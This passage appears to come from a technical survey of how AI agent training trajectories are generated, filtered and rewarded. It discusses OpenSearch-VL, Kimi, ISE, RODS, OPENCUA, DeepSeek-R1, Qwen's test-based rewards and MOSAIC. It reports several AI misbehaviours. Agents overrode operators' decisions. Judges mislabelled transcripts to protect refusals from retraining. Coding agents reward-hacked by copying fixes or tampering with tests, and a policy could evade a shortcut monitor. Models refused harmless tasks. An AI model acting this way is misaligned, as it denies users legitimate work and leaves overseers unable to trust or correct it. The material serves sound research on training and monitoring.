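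These agents were open about acting on an ethical view, but they made a decision that belonged to someone else. The advice data was meant to teach models to raise their objections and leave the decision to people instead. Lynch and colleagues tested finished models, so their results cannot show whether such data makes these interventions more or less common. They also adjusted the scenarios until some models failed, which makes the rates a poor basis for ranking developers.

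The study's other experiment tested the judges that such data depends on. A judge read transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction. The right answer was always "no". When the prompt added that transcripts labeled "no" would be used to train the refusals out of future models, five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62 to 86 percent of calls. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 74 percent of calls, but in only 3 percent when the prompt said that transcripts labeled "yes" would be used this way instead. With a stricter definition of following instructions, the five judges' error rates fell to between 7 and 23 percent, though most of them then declined to give any label much more often.

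## Generating trajectories for training: OpenSearch-VL

A developer can get five candidate answers for a chat preference by sending the same prompt to a model five times. Five attempts at the kettle refund take more preparation, and the choices made in that preparation shape the data before any judge evaluates it. The agent needs a shop database that contains the order, a refund tool that works, and someone to play the customer. The developer has to restore the database after each attempt, or the next one will start with the refund already paid. Someone must also write a task that an agent cannot finish without the tools, and find a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded.

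*OpenSearch-VL* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for an agent that answers questions about pictures. The team, from Tencent and three universities, gave the agent seven tools. Two search the web, by text or by image. Three improve a poor picture by sharpening, enlarging or straightening it, and the other two crop a picture or read the text in it. This agent only reads the web, so nothing needs to be restored between attempts. The environment still varies, because search rankings drift and some pages fail to load.

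### Questions that one search cannot answer

The pipeline starts with a program that picks an English Wikipedia article with a suitable photograph and follows two to four links at random from one article to the next. It avoids articles with more than 10,000 incoming links, such as those on countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then writes a question whose answer is a short fact from the last article. In one example, the path runs from Australia Zoo to Steve Irwin, who managed it, and then to his wife, Terri Irwin. The answer is the date she became an Australian citizen.

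If the question named Terri Irwin, one search would answer it. The pipeline therefore replaces the names with descriptions, so that the question asks about the wife of the man who took over the zoo in 1991. An LLM checks that each description fits only one person or thing. Finally, the pipeline replaces the zoo's name with a photograph. The agent has to recognise the zoo, find out who ran it, identify his wife and look up the date.

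The LLM's check is imperfect. It rejected "the son of the founders" as a description of Steve Irwin because the founders had three children, although the other two were daughters. That mistake only removed a usable description. Accepting an ambiguous description would leave a question with two right answers, and the pipeline would later throw away correct trajectories.

Chen and colleagues added questions from three public datasets. To filter out easy questions, they tested Qwen3-VL-32B, an open vision model, on every question without tools and then with a single image search, and removed those it solved. They blurred, shrank or tilted the picture in a random tenth of the remaining questions so that the agent would have to repair it before searching.

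### Five expert attempts and two filters

Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each question five times with the live tools. GPT-4o compared each final answer with the known one, and the team discarded the trajectories with wrong answers. GPT-5.4 then assessed whether the agent in each remaining trajectory used its tools sensibly, reasoned consistently with the tool results, and avoided needless repetition. The 36,592 trajectories that passed both filters averaged 6.3 tool turns each. Chen and colleagues used them for supervised fine-tuning of smaller Qwen models, excluding the tool results from the loss.

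The second filter checks the process, but it still keeps or rejects the whole trajectory. Fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate every turn of a kept trajectory equally.

To see which parts of the pipeline mattered, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Fine-tuning data | Average score on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 53.7 |
| Full pipeline | 64.6 |
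| Without the damaged pictures | 63.3 |
| Without the removal of easy questions | 56.4 |
| Without replacing names by descriptions | 54.3 |
| Without tying the picture to the start of the path | 53.1 |

The last two versions did about as well as the model with no fine-tuning, even though a much stronger model had supplied the trajectories. If a question allows a shortcut, an expert model can take it, and the resulting trajectory contains little searching to learn from. These experiments all concern the questions, and none removed a filter on the trajectories, so they do not show how much the process judge adds to a simple check of the answer. Chen and colleagues also did not repeat the training runs because of the expense, which makes the 1.3-point difference less certain than those above eight points.

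### Simulated tools and users

An agent that only reads can practise on live services, but this is a poor way to learn to trade shares or issue refunds. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a pipeline that simulates most of the environment. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 more, for areas such as financial trading and robot control. It combined tools with different system prompts to produce thousands of agents, and generated tasks for each one. Every task had a rubric that set out the criteria for success, the expected patterns of tool use and what to check along the way.

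A language model plays the user, with a personality and a writing style. A simulator replaces the tools and updates a stored state after every call, so a booking the agent makes in one turn still exists in the next. The simulator also deliberately returns some failures and partial results. An LLM judge then grades each trajectory against the rubric, and Moonshot keeps only those that meet the success criteria.

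This design covers far more kinds of work than live services could, but little in it is checked against a real system. If the simulator accepts a malformed request that the real service would reject, the agent learns to make that request, and the judge scores the attempt as a success. The K2 report acknowledges that simulation has limited fidelity. For coding tasks, Moonshot used real sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and ran test suites on the results.

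Moonshot trained Kimi K3, a successor to K2 with 2.8 trillion parameters, by running agents in real computing environments. *Kimi K3* (2026) highlights reinforcement learning in its summary of post-training, and codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that the agent training used 51 million sandboxes. Each was a microVM, a small virtual machine that gives an agent its own computer. K2's training had already used more than 10,000 sandboxes at a time, so the change seems to be more in emphasis than in method. Moonshot may still have used simulated tools, which can imitate services that nobody can install in a virtual machine.

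### Users who respond to what happened

According to *ISE* ("Intent, Simulate, Execute"; Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), simulated users often drift into talking like an assistant or make requests that assume something happened on the computer when it did not. To address the second problem, ISE runs every command for real before the user writes again.

Each trajectory starts from an intent, which combines a fictional person, two or three areas of work, three to six tasks and a level of difficulty. The agent works in its own copy of a computer workspace, restored from a saved snapshot. After the agent runs its commands and replies, the simulated user reads the conversation so far and decides whether the job is finished and, if not, what to ask for next. Trajectories can therefore include failures and changes of plan that nobody scripted. In one, the simulated user is a product manager who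 wants to synchronise files with GitHub, but GitHub rejects the access token. The user gives up on synchronising and asks the agent to continue with the local files. The agent then writes an analysis script, runs it and schedules it to run again.

The final dataset has 23,132 trajectories, which average about eight rounds and 29 tool calls. A round is one user message and everything the agent does before the next one. Fine-tuning on the dataset raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 19.3 to 37.7 percent on 114 tasks from ClawEval, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. When Luo and colleagues cut every trajectory off after its first round, the rate reached only 28.1 percent. The model trained on single rounds could do the first part of a job but failed when the user later mentioned "that script you just wrote". The cut also removed most of each trajectory's text, and Luo and colleagues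 treat the comparison as only indicative.

They discard any run in which the simulated user has not declared the job complete before a cap on the number of rounds. This check relies on an LLM's judgment, although they describe it as independent of any LLM for goals that the environment can verify. The commands and error codes are real, but the simulated user is itself an LLM and decides largely on the basis of the agent's reply, so it could believe a false report that a file had been saved. A program that inspected the workspace would be a stronger check, like the tests used for code in Qwen's software tasks.

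### New tasks at the limit of the policy's ability

The pipelines above fix their tasks in advance, while the policy changes throughout training. This matters most for GRPO, which gets no signal from a task that the policy always solves or never solves. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction $p$ of the attempts in a group succeed. From the GRPO formula, the average size of the advantage in that group is

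$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|\hat{A}_i| = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

With 16 attempts, this equals 1 when eight succeed, about 0.48 when one succeeds, and 0 when none do. As the policy improves, more of the tasks in a fixed set approach a 100% success rate.

*RODS* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replenishes the training set during training. Its reward runs from 0 to 1, with partial credit for partly completed tasks. The system looks for tasks on which the current policy averages between 0.20 and 0.85 over 16 rollouts, giving priority to those near 0.5. GRPO already uses these rollouts, so the search requires no extra ones. Another model, Qwen3-32B, then plans a new task with a different story and data but similar dependencies between tool calls. The system runs the planned calls in a simulated environment to make sure they work, turns them into user requests, and rewrites those requests together into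 one coherent conversation. New tasks join the training set at the start of the next pass through the data, and the system drops them if the policy masters them or they prove too hard.

Fang and colleagues started from 400 tasks of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark, and tested on 400 others. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 50.0 percent after training on the fixed set and 56.0 percent with RODS. When the system chose the tasks to imitate at random, the model scored 51.25 percent, so most of the gain came from targeting the right difficulty. The gap between random and targeted choice is 19 of the 400 test tasks.

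A comparable model trained on 17,000 trajectories from an offline pipeline scored 56.5 percent. Fang and colleagues conclude that RODS needs about a twentieth of the data, because it keeps only about 800 tasks in use at a time. But this compares tasks with trajectories, and the policy attempts each task 16 times each time it comes up. The model that writes the tasks also occupied eight additional GPUs.

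RODS also differs from OpenSearch-VL in the source of its trajectories. The generating model supplies the tasks, but the policy produces the trajectories used for training, including failed ones.

### What a filter removes

Keeping only successful trajectories changes the mix of tasks as well as the quality of the behaviour. If an expert solves a task with probability $p$, five attempts yield $5p$ successes on average. A task with $p = 0.9$ therefore contributes 4.5 trajectories on average, while one with $p = 0.1$ contributes 0.5. About 59 percent of tasks with $p = 0.1$ contribute none, because all five attempts fail. As a result, the dataset contains disproportionately many trajectories from tasks the expert finds easy. Developers can correct for this by capping the number of trajectories per task or by making more attempts at the hard ones.

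Filtering on answers keeps some examples of recovery, such as a trajectory in which the agent looks up the wrong person, notices the mistake and finds the right answer. But it removes trajectories in which the agent deals sensibly with a series of broken pages and never reaches the answer. A process filter may remove more recoveries, because a recovery begins with a step that looks like poor tool use.

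Correct refusals are more likely to be discarded. Every question in OpenSearch-VL has a known answer, so an agent that honestly reports finding too little evidence always fails the first filter. In the shop example, a filter on payments would keep run A, which skipped the identity check, and discard run B, in which the refund tool timed out. ISE's rule has a similar weakness, because a user whose request the agent has rightly declined may never declare the job complete.

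The safety scores in ISE are weak, mixed evidence on whether this matters in practice. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score on ClawEval from 0.930 to 0.965, but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's from 0.939 to 0.705. Luo and colleagues did not test what caused these changes, and the filter is only one possibility.

A more direct remedy is to include tasks that should end in a refusal or a question, and to count that ending as success. RODS does some of this by removing a tool or making a detail in the request vague, which forces the agent to ask. On test tasks with a missing detail, its model scored 44 percent, compared with 35 percent for the model trained on the fixed set.

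Some developers do not use a filter. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is about a different model family from Kimi's, describes training data that prioritizes diversity and comes from many pipelines without verification. Its developers used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write both tasks and trajectories for fine-tuning, which improved their model. This suggests that unchecked data can be useful when the teachers are strong, but it does not show that checking the data would not have helped.

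### Learning from flawed trajectories

Even with perfect filtering, Claude's trajectories only show what to do in situations that Claude reaches, and the trained model may reach others. Suppose a smaller model has a 2 percent chance at each turn of making a mistake that Claude would not make. It would complete six turns without such a mistake in 89 percent of runs, but 64 turns, the average for the SWE-bench set-up described earlier, in only 27 percent. In the other runs, it has to continue from a situation that Claude's trajectories may not cover.

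*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem by keeping demonstrations that contain mistakes, such as stray clicks and detours. Its dataset contains 22,625 tasks that people carried out on their own computers, with an average of 18.6 steps. Earlier projects had asked for demonstrations with no wrong steps, which Wang and colleagues argue limits a model's ability to notice and repair errors. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the screenshots before and after every action and explain why any action was wrong or unnecessary. Training masks the loss on those steps but keeps them in the history, so the model learns from the corrections that follow without learning to make the mistakes. The loss mask therefore covers actions the agent should not copy, as well as text it did not write.

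Claude also wrote reasoning for the correct steps, which included reflection on earlier errors. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on the desktop benchmark OSWorld to 15.3 percent, from 11.5 percent with shorter reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspect that better self-correction explains the gain. But the experiment varied the reasoning and did not compare demonstrations with and without errors, so the benefit of keeping the errors is plausible but untested.

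People's mistakes may also differ from a model's. Wang and colleagues observe that when current agents are allowed more steps, they often waste them on repetitive loops, which a person would soon abandon. Their largest model's success rate on OSWorld tasks barely changed when the limit rose from 50 steps to 100 (44.9 versus 45.0 percent), partly because most tasks need fewer than 50.

A model encounters its own mistakes when it generates the trajectories itself, so Chen and colleagues followed fine-tuning with GRPO on about 8,000 further questions. The answer counted for 80 percent of the reward and the quality of the searches for 20 percent, and badly formed or failed tool calls reduced the total. In a sample of 160,000 rollouts, 30 percent ended in three tool errors in a row. Ordinary GRPO would usually penalise every turn in such a rollout, including sensible searches made before the errors.

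Chen and colleagues compared four ways of handling these rollouts, starting from a fine-tuned model that scored 64.6. Ordinary GRPO reached 67.6, and discarding the broken rollouts reached 67.7. Masking only the part after the breakdown raised the score to 69.1. The best version, at 71.8, kept this masking and also set any negative advantage for a broken rollout to zero, so that training could reinforce its early turns but never penalise them. Because 92 percent of the broken rollouts had scored below their group's average, most of their early turns were neither reinforced nor penalised. The rule also protects turns that deserve a penalty, since it treats three malformed tool calls in a row the same as three timeouts in a row, which may be bad luck.

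## Rewarding only the final result: Qwen's software tasks

OpenSearch-VL's reward combined the correctness of the answer with the quality of the searches that led to it. Developers of coding agents often base the reward only on the results of tests run on the agent's final code.

Rewarding only the final result has several advantages. Tests take few resources to run and usually give the same result on the same code. Nobody grades the intermediate turns, so the policy cannot learn to tailor them to a grader, and it can use methods that a human labeller would have marked down as odd. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains agents to build web pages, gives one reward at the end of each run because that is "the hardest to exploit".

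*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made a similar argument about reasoning models. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with GRPO and rewarded it only for a correct final answer in the required format. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model tried. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model also began to check and revise its own work, although DeepSeek did not directly reward it for doing so.

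DeepSeek had also tried a process reward model, which scores the steps of the reasoning, but set it aside for three reasons. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, steps are hard to check for correctness, because models may label them poorly and human labeling does not scale. Third, the policy learns to exploit the process reward model, and retraining that model takes compute and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek still found process rewards useful for ranking finished answers, and it cautioned that its own failure did not prove the approach unworkable.

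Those reasons concern single answers written without tools. For agents, the first is weaker because every tool call marks a natural boundary between steps, but the second is often stronger because intermediate steps are usually harder to check. Rewarding only the result also had a drawback for R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

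### Outcome rewards on long tasks

Yang, Shi and colleagues (*T1*, 2026) used outcome rewards to train a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model to work in a Linux terminal. Each task has its own checks, which run once, after the agent has finished. The reward is the number of checks passed divided by 20. This is an outcome reward with partial credit, because it measures the final state, though Yang and colleagues call it a "dense process reward".

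Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4 to 64.0 percent, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 in the same set-up (63.8 percent). The 64.0 comes from the best checkpoint on a benchmark of 89 tasks, so it may slightly overstate the model's performance. The paper also highlights tasks with more than 300 tool calls, but the average training run grew from about 10 turns to 21, and the benchmark runs stopped at 60 turns. The results are therefore better evidence about runs of tens of turns than about runs of hundreds.

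A single number at the end can still give different signals to different turns. Yang and colleagues train a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from the run so far. In their set-up, the advantage of a token is

$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(h_t)$$

where $R$ is the final reward, $h_t$ is the run up to token $t$, and $V(h_t)$ is the critic's prediction at that point. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 at the start and 0.6 once the agent has found the bug, and the run ends with 0.5. The first tokens get +0.2, and the tokens just after the discovery get −0.1. GRPO would have given all of them the same advantage. The method depends on the critic, though, and a poor one will assign credit to the wrong turns.

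An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward reached only 47.2 percent. It started from a weaker model and used different tasks, so the difference does not measure the benefit of partial credit. Yang and colleagues added partial credit because the policy rarely completed their hard tasks, and a pass-or-fail reward gives zero to every incomplete attempt.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that pass-or-fail rewards are enough if the policy attempts each task often enough. GRPO needs a mix of successes and failures in a group, and if each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ attempts is mixed is

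$$P_{\text{sig}}(p,n) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For a task with $p = 0.05$, this is 34 percent with 8 attempts and 81 percent with 32. Pu and colleagues used groups of 32 to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. They kept the hardest tasks, which earlier studies had dropped as harmful, and added a penalty that held the policy near its starting point. The average success rate on the standard test tasks rose from 32.4 to 83.2 percent. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on the same principles raised its success rate on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified from 31.3 to 47.9 percent.

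In retraining experiments, cutting the groups to 8 attempts lowered the score by 16.4 points, although it also reduced the total amount of practice. Replacing the pass-or-fail reward with partial credit lowered the score by 1.8 points. Pu and colleagues trained each variant only once, so the second result suggests that partial credit was unnecessary here but is weak evidence that it does harm. The result is also compatible with the experience of Yang and colleagues, who made one attempt per task at each training step. A hard task attempted once will usually score zero unless partial progress earns credit.

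Running large groups of attempts takes a lot of compute, though testing the results takes little. Pu's training run had 90 tasks, 32 attempts at each and 90 training steps, which comes to about 259,000 rollouts. Yang and colleagues put one batch of rollouts at hundreds of sandbox-hours.

The trained AppWorld model solved more tasks in one attempt (86.9 percent, in its leaderboard run) than the original model solved at least once in four (58.9 percent). *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents stay ahead of their base models as both get more attempts, although the lead can shrink or reverse when the agents have few turns. Training on outcomes seems to extend what a policy can do, not only make its existing successes more frequent. Neither study examines whether a human labeller would have rejected the new methods.

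### From a code change to a training task

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, examines what a test-based reward needs in order to work. The paper covers several kinds of reward, including one based on developers' replies, and begins with software tasks that have tests.

Each task starts from a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) linked to a description of a problem. An automated pipeline splits the accepted change into the fix and its tests, restores the project to its state before the fix, and puts it in an isolated container. The agent gets the description and the old code. When it finishes, a script runs the tests and returns pass or fail.

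For every script, the pipeline checks that the tests fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is in place. If either condition isn't met, another agent tries to repair the script. Because people have already written the problem, the fix and the tests, the pipeline can produce tasks in large numbers. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, describes more than 10,000 automatically checked environments for software, terminal and search tasks.

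These checks show that the tests can distinguish the original fix from the original bug, but not whether a different fix would pass or whether the description contains enough information to write one.

### When the tests and the instructions disagree

A wrong solution that passes the tests (a false positive) teaches the policy a mistake, and a correct solution that fails them (a false negative) is penalised. The Qwen Team gives examples from existing datasets. In one, the reported problem is that a Python package will not load when an optional component is missing, but the tests check unrelated physics calculations, so an agent could pass them without fixing the problem. In another, the instruction is "Code to delete a dataset", and the tests require an output message that includes the original programmer's spelling mistake. A third task refers the reader to a private Slack channel.

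The spelling mistake could do more harm than wasting a task. Nearly every honest attempt would fail, but an attempt that found and copied the original fix would also copy the mistake and pass. As the only success in a group of 16, that attempt would get an advantage of +3.87. A false negative like this therefore makes training reinforce only copying.

To remove such tasks, the Qwen Team built a quality judge, an LLM agent that explores the container, runs commands and reads the tests, sometimes with the original fix as a reference. It decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match the instruction. When given worked examples and the original fix, the judge had an F1 score against human labels of 0.91 for clarity and 0.81 for the match between instruction and tests. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) The second judgment is harder because the judge has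 to work out from the source code what the tests cover.

The judge flagged a much larger share of tasks as bad among those a Qwen model never solved than among those it often solved. A low success rate may therefore mean that a task is broken rather than hard, so Pu's advice to keep the hardest tasks depends on sound tests.

Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified, which people had already curated. Yang and colleagues used a similar LLM audit, which gave the most weight to whether the instructions matched the checks. After 70 training steps, their model scored 61.8 percent when trained on audited tasks and 59.9 percent when trained on a larger, unaudited set. The gap is fewer than two of the benchmark's 89 tasks, so the audit's effect on the final score remains uncertain.

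### Passing by a shortcut

A second problem, which better tests do not solve, is that the reward depends only on the final code, so an agent that copied the fix from the internet gets the same reward as one that worked it out. The shop agent that skipped the identity check also benefited from scoring that ignored how it reached its result. In the coding case, however, the policy can learn to seek out the shortcut, which makes it reward hacking.

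The Qwen Team first tried to remove shortcuts from the environment. It deleted later changes from each project's history, since they could reveal the fix, and turned off network access for tasks that did not need it. It then had an automated reviewer look for suspicious behaviour in a Qwen model's training runs. Overall, 60 percent of these runs passed the tests. Runs in which the agent interfered with the tests or the testing set-up passed less often. Runs in which it obtained an existing solution made up only 4 percent of the total, but 72 percent of them passed.

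The Qwen Team takes the lower pass rates as a sign that its precautions had reduced the advantage of several known shortcuts. That is plausible, but the rates could also be low because agents tamper mainly when they are already failing, so these figures are not enough to tell whether tampering helped.

The team next added a behaviour monitor that reads the whole trajectory, including the commands, the files opened, the network requests and the final change. It compares these with a list of patterns, each specifying the evidence to look for, the risk and the response. When a run matches a high-risk pattern, a penalty on its tokens reduces the reward it would have earned for passing. After each stretch of training, an LLM reviewer examines a sample of new runs, prioritising those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team adds recurring new shortcuts to the list before training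 continues.

The effect depends on which success rate is measured. The table gives averages over SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. The first row is the sum of the next two.

| Share of runs | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Passed without a monitored shortcut ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a monitored shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
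| Used a monitored shortcut, whether or not it passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |

The model trained without the monitor passed the tests more often, but on SWE-bench Verified, more than half of its passes involved a monitored shortcut. A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen it. During training without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high or even rise while clean successes fell sharply, because shortcuts were replacing them.

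### What a clean success measures

Clean successes rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent because many more runs avoided the monitored shortcuts, with no improvement in how often such runs passed. In the model trained without the monitor, 62 percent of runs used no monitored shortcut, and about 65 percent of those passed. With the monitor, nearly all runs avoided shortcuts, and about 61 percent of those passed. This comparison may be unfair to the monitored model, since the other model may have used shortcuts mainly on harder tasks, leaving easier ones among its clean runs. Testing both models with the shortcuts blocked would be a better comparison of programming skill. In a separate experiment on building whole repositories, the Qwen Team did test its models with network access disabled.

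The monitor also both supplies the penalty during training and decides afterwards which successes count as clean. The fall from 28.57 to 0.56 percent shows that the policy nearly stopped using the shortcuts the monitor recognises. If the policy had switched to a shortcut missing from the monitor's list, those runs would count as clean. The regular reviews make this less likely, but their findings feed back into the same monitor. A stronger check would be for people, or a second monitor not used in training, to review a sample of the clean successes.

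The definition of a shortcut is also partly specific to training. A programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug would normally use it. The Qwen Team penalises searching for one because an agent that copies the answer gets no practice at repairing code. If the penalty is too broad, it could discourage an agent from looking things up when it should.

Other models also take shortcuts. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks, reports reward hacking in 13.8 percent of runs, even though its developers had reviewed the tests for loopholes. Runs average 27 million tokens, so reading every trajectory is a large job. Using the monitor therefore removes part of the original reason for outcome rewards, because training again depends on a judge of the agent's behaviour, which uses compute and which the policy may learn to evade. However, the monitor's task is narrower than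 grading every turn, because it only has to recognise forbidden ways of passing and the policy can still choose among legitimate methods.

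## Comparing two whole trajectories: MOSAIC

The Qwen Team could reward coding agents by running tests, but tests can't generally determine whether an agent was right to refuse a request or should have looked at a file before deleting it. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research trained agents on such decisions with a reward that comes mainly from an LLM judge. The judge reads two complete attempts at the same task and picks the better one. The team developed this method, called MOSAIC, because safety training on chats often fails to carry over to tool use.

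### Plan, check, then act or refuse

In each turn, the agent writes a plan. It may then write a separate safety check, in which it assesses whether the planned action could do harm, whether it is reversible, and whether the last tool result revealed a new risk. The turn ends with a tool call, a final answer, or a call to a refusal tool, which stops the run and records the agent's reason for refusing.

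The policy learns when a check is worth writing. On one benchmark, the trained Qwen2.5-7B wrote a check in 72 percent of its turns, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking did so in only 0.1 percent because it kept its safety reasoning in its ordinary plan.

A refusal ends the run, so the agent cannot refuse in words and then carry on with the task. It can still do harm in an early turn and refuse later. The check is text that the model generates, and the agent's next action may not follow from it.

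### From six verdicts to a reward

The training tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench, a dataset of about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some requests are harmful, some are harmless, and others can be carried out safely or unsafely. Many tasks contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in the user's message or in a tool result. The dataset has its own safety labels, but MOSAIC does not use them as rewards.

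The policy attempts each task four times, which gives six possible pairs. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, compares each pair once, in random order. It sees the plans and tool calls as well as the final answer, and it may declare a tie. The reward for trajectory $\tau_i$ is its total over the three comparisons it takes part in:

$$r_{\text{align}}(\tau_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(\tau_i, \tau_j)$$

where $P(\tau_i, \tau_j)$ is 1 if the judge prefers $\tau_i$ to $\tau_j$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. MOSAIC adds up to two points for correctly formatted output and subtracts a penalty for turns of more than 400 tokens. GRPO then compares the four totals. MOSAIC therefore judges pairs but trains on groups, with one advantage for each run.

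Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a summary of research on sound frequencies in therapy. The last column below shows the result of applying the GRPO formula to the judge's points alone.

| Run | What the agent did | Verdicts | Points | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refused | Beat 2 and 3, lost to 4 | 2 | +0.63 |
| 2 | Answered from general knowledge | Tied with 3 and 4, lost to 1 | 1 | −0.63 |
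| 3 | Listed frequency ranges from memory | Tied with 2, lost to 1 and 4 | 0.5 | −1.26 |
| 4 | Found a research file and summarised it | Beat 1 and 3, tied with 2 | 2.5 | +1.26 |

The verdicts are inconsistent, since run 4 beat run 1 and run 1 beat run 2, yet run 2 tied with run 4. Adding up the points still produces a ranking. The refusal's second place is more worrying, because training then makes the refusal more likely, even though the request was harmless and the judge's instructions favour helping in unclear cases.

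The six verdicts always distribute six points, so the four runs average 1.5 points each, whether all of them are dangerous or all are exemplary. Like Bradley–Terry scores, these points rank the runs but do not show whether any of them is acceptable.

### Harm, refusals and ordinary tasks

Agarwal and colleagues trained four open models and compared each with its untrained version on benchmarks outside the training data. AgentHarm pairs harmful tasks with similar harmless ones, and Agent Security Bench tests resistance to injections. In the table, the arrows point from the untrained model to the trained one.

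| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score, from 0 to 1 | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.02 → 0.03 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% | 98% → 98% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% | 34% → 39% |
| Injections followed, user's message | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% | 31% → 26% |
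| Injections followed, tool result | 40% → 33% | 46% → 43% | 28% → 39% | 30% → 18% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% | 84% → 79% |

Training did not make every model safer. Phi-4, which had refused far too many harmless tasks, became more useful but also easier to attack. Qwen3-4B-Thinking completed nearly twice as many harmless tasks after training, and its turns were about a quarter as long. Agarwal and colleagues did not train a version without the length penalty, so the judge may account for only part of the gain in completed tasks.

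On two further benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B's score on ordinary tool tasks with several user messages rose from 21.0 to 28.5 percent, and the share of runs in which it leaked private information fell from 32 to 26 percent. Phi-4 also leaked less, but mostly because its responses were less helpful.

Most of these results come from one training run per model. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-7B run six times, the harm score averaged 0.10 but ranged from 0.03 to 0.15. The model from one repeat followed 56 percent of the injections in user messages, about as many as the untrained model.

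GPT-4o and GPT-5 received only the MOSAIC prompt and the refusal tool because the researchers could not train them. Refusals rose from zero to more than 90 percent on harmful tasks, but also from zero to 19 percent for GPT-4o and 24 percent for GPT-5 on harmless ones. Giving a model an explicit way to refuse, with instructions to use it, can thus change its behaviour a great deal without any preference data.

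### Pairs or separate scores

Agarwal and colleagues prefer comparing pairs of runs partly because a judge that scores each run alone needs a written standard that fits every task. Their published prompts weaken this argument, because the pairwise and single-run versions contain the same three rules: refuse harmful tasks at once, do not refuse harmless ones even if the tools fail, and prefer helping in unclear cases.

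MOSAIC also argues that a pairwise judge provides more training signal. The single-run judge labels each run "appropriate" or "inappropriate", and if all four runs get the same label, it provides no training signal for GRPO. A pairwise judge can still separate two acceptable runs when only one of them based its answer on tool results. This advantage shrank during training because the share of ties rose from about half to three quarters. If all six comparisons are ties, only format and length can separate the runs, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even small differences in them.

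To test the choice of pairwise comparison, Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B once with single-run labels. This model refused 79 percent of harmful tasks, compared with 87 percent for the pairwise version, and followed 44 percent of injections in tool results, compared with 33 percent. They treat the difference in injections as meaningful because 44 percent lies outside the 95 percent confidence interval from six repeats of the pairwise version. But that interval is for the average of the repeats, and one repeat reached 43 percent. The experiment also tested pairwise comparison only against a two-way label, although scoring each run from 1 to 10 would also produce fewer ties.

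The evidence for the separate safety check is stronger. Without it, the model refused 59 percent of harmful tasks, a lower rate than in any of the six repeats, although it followed fewer injections in tool results (24 percent). Most of the safety gains remained when the open model Kimi-K2 replaced GPT-4o as judge, but the trained agent refused 24 percent of harmless tasks.

### Earlier comparisons of whole runs

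LLM agents have been trained on preferences between whole runs since at least 2024, when Song, Yin and colleagues introduced exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO) in *Trial and Error*. They fine-tuned a model on expert trajectories and then had it attempt the same tasks. Whenever the expert's run and the model's run earned different rewards, they paired the two and marked the one with the higher reward as preferred. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and on two of the three benchmarks they had the improved model make new attempts for a second round of training.

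With Llama-2-7B, ETO raised the average reward on WebShop from 63.1 to 67.4 out of 100, and on unfamiliar variations of the science experiments in ScienceWorld from 53.0 to 65.0. Adding the model's own successes to the fine-tuning data reached only 54.3 on those variations, which suggests that the model learned something from the failures. However, ETO counts the sensible turns of a failed run as part of the losing side.

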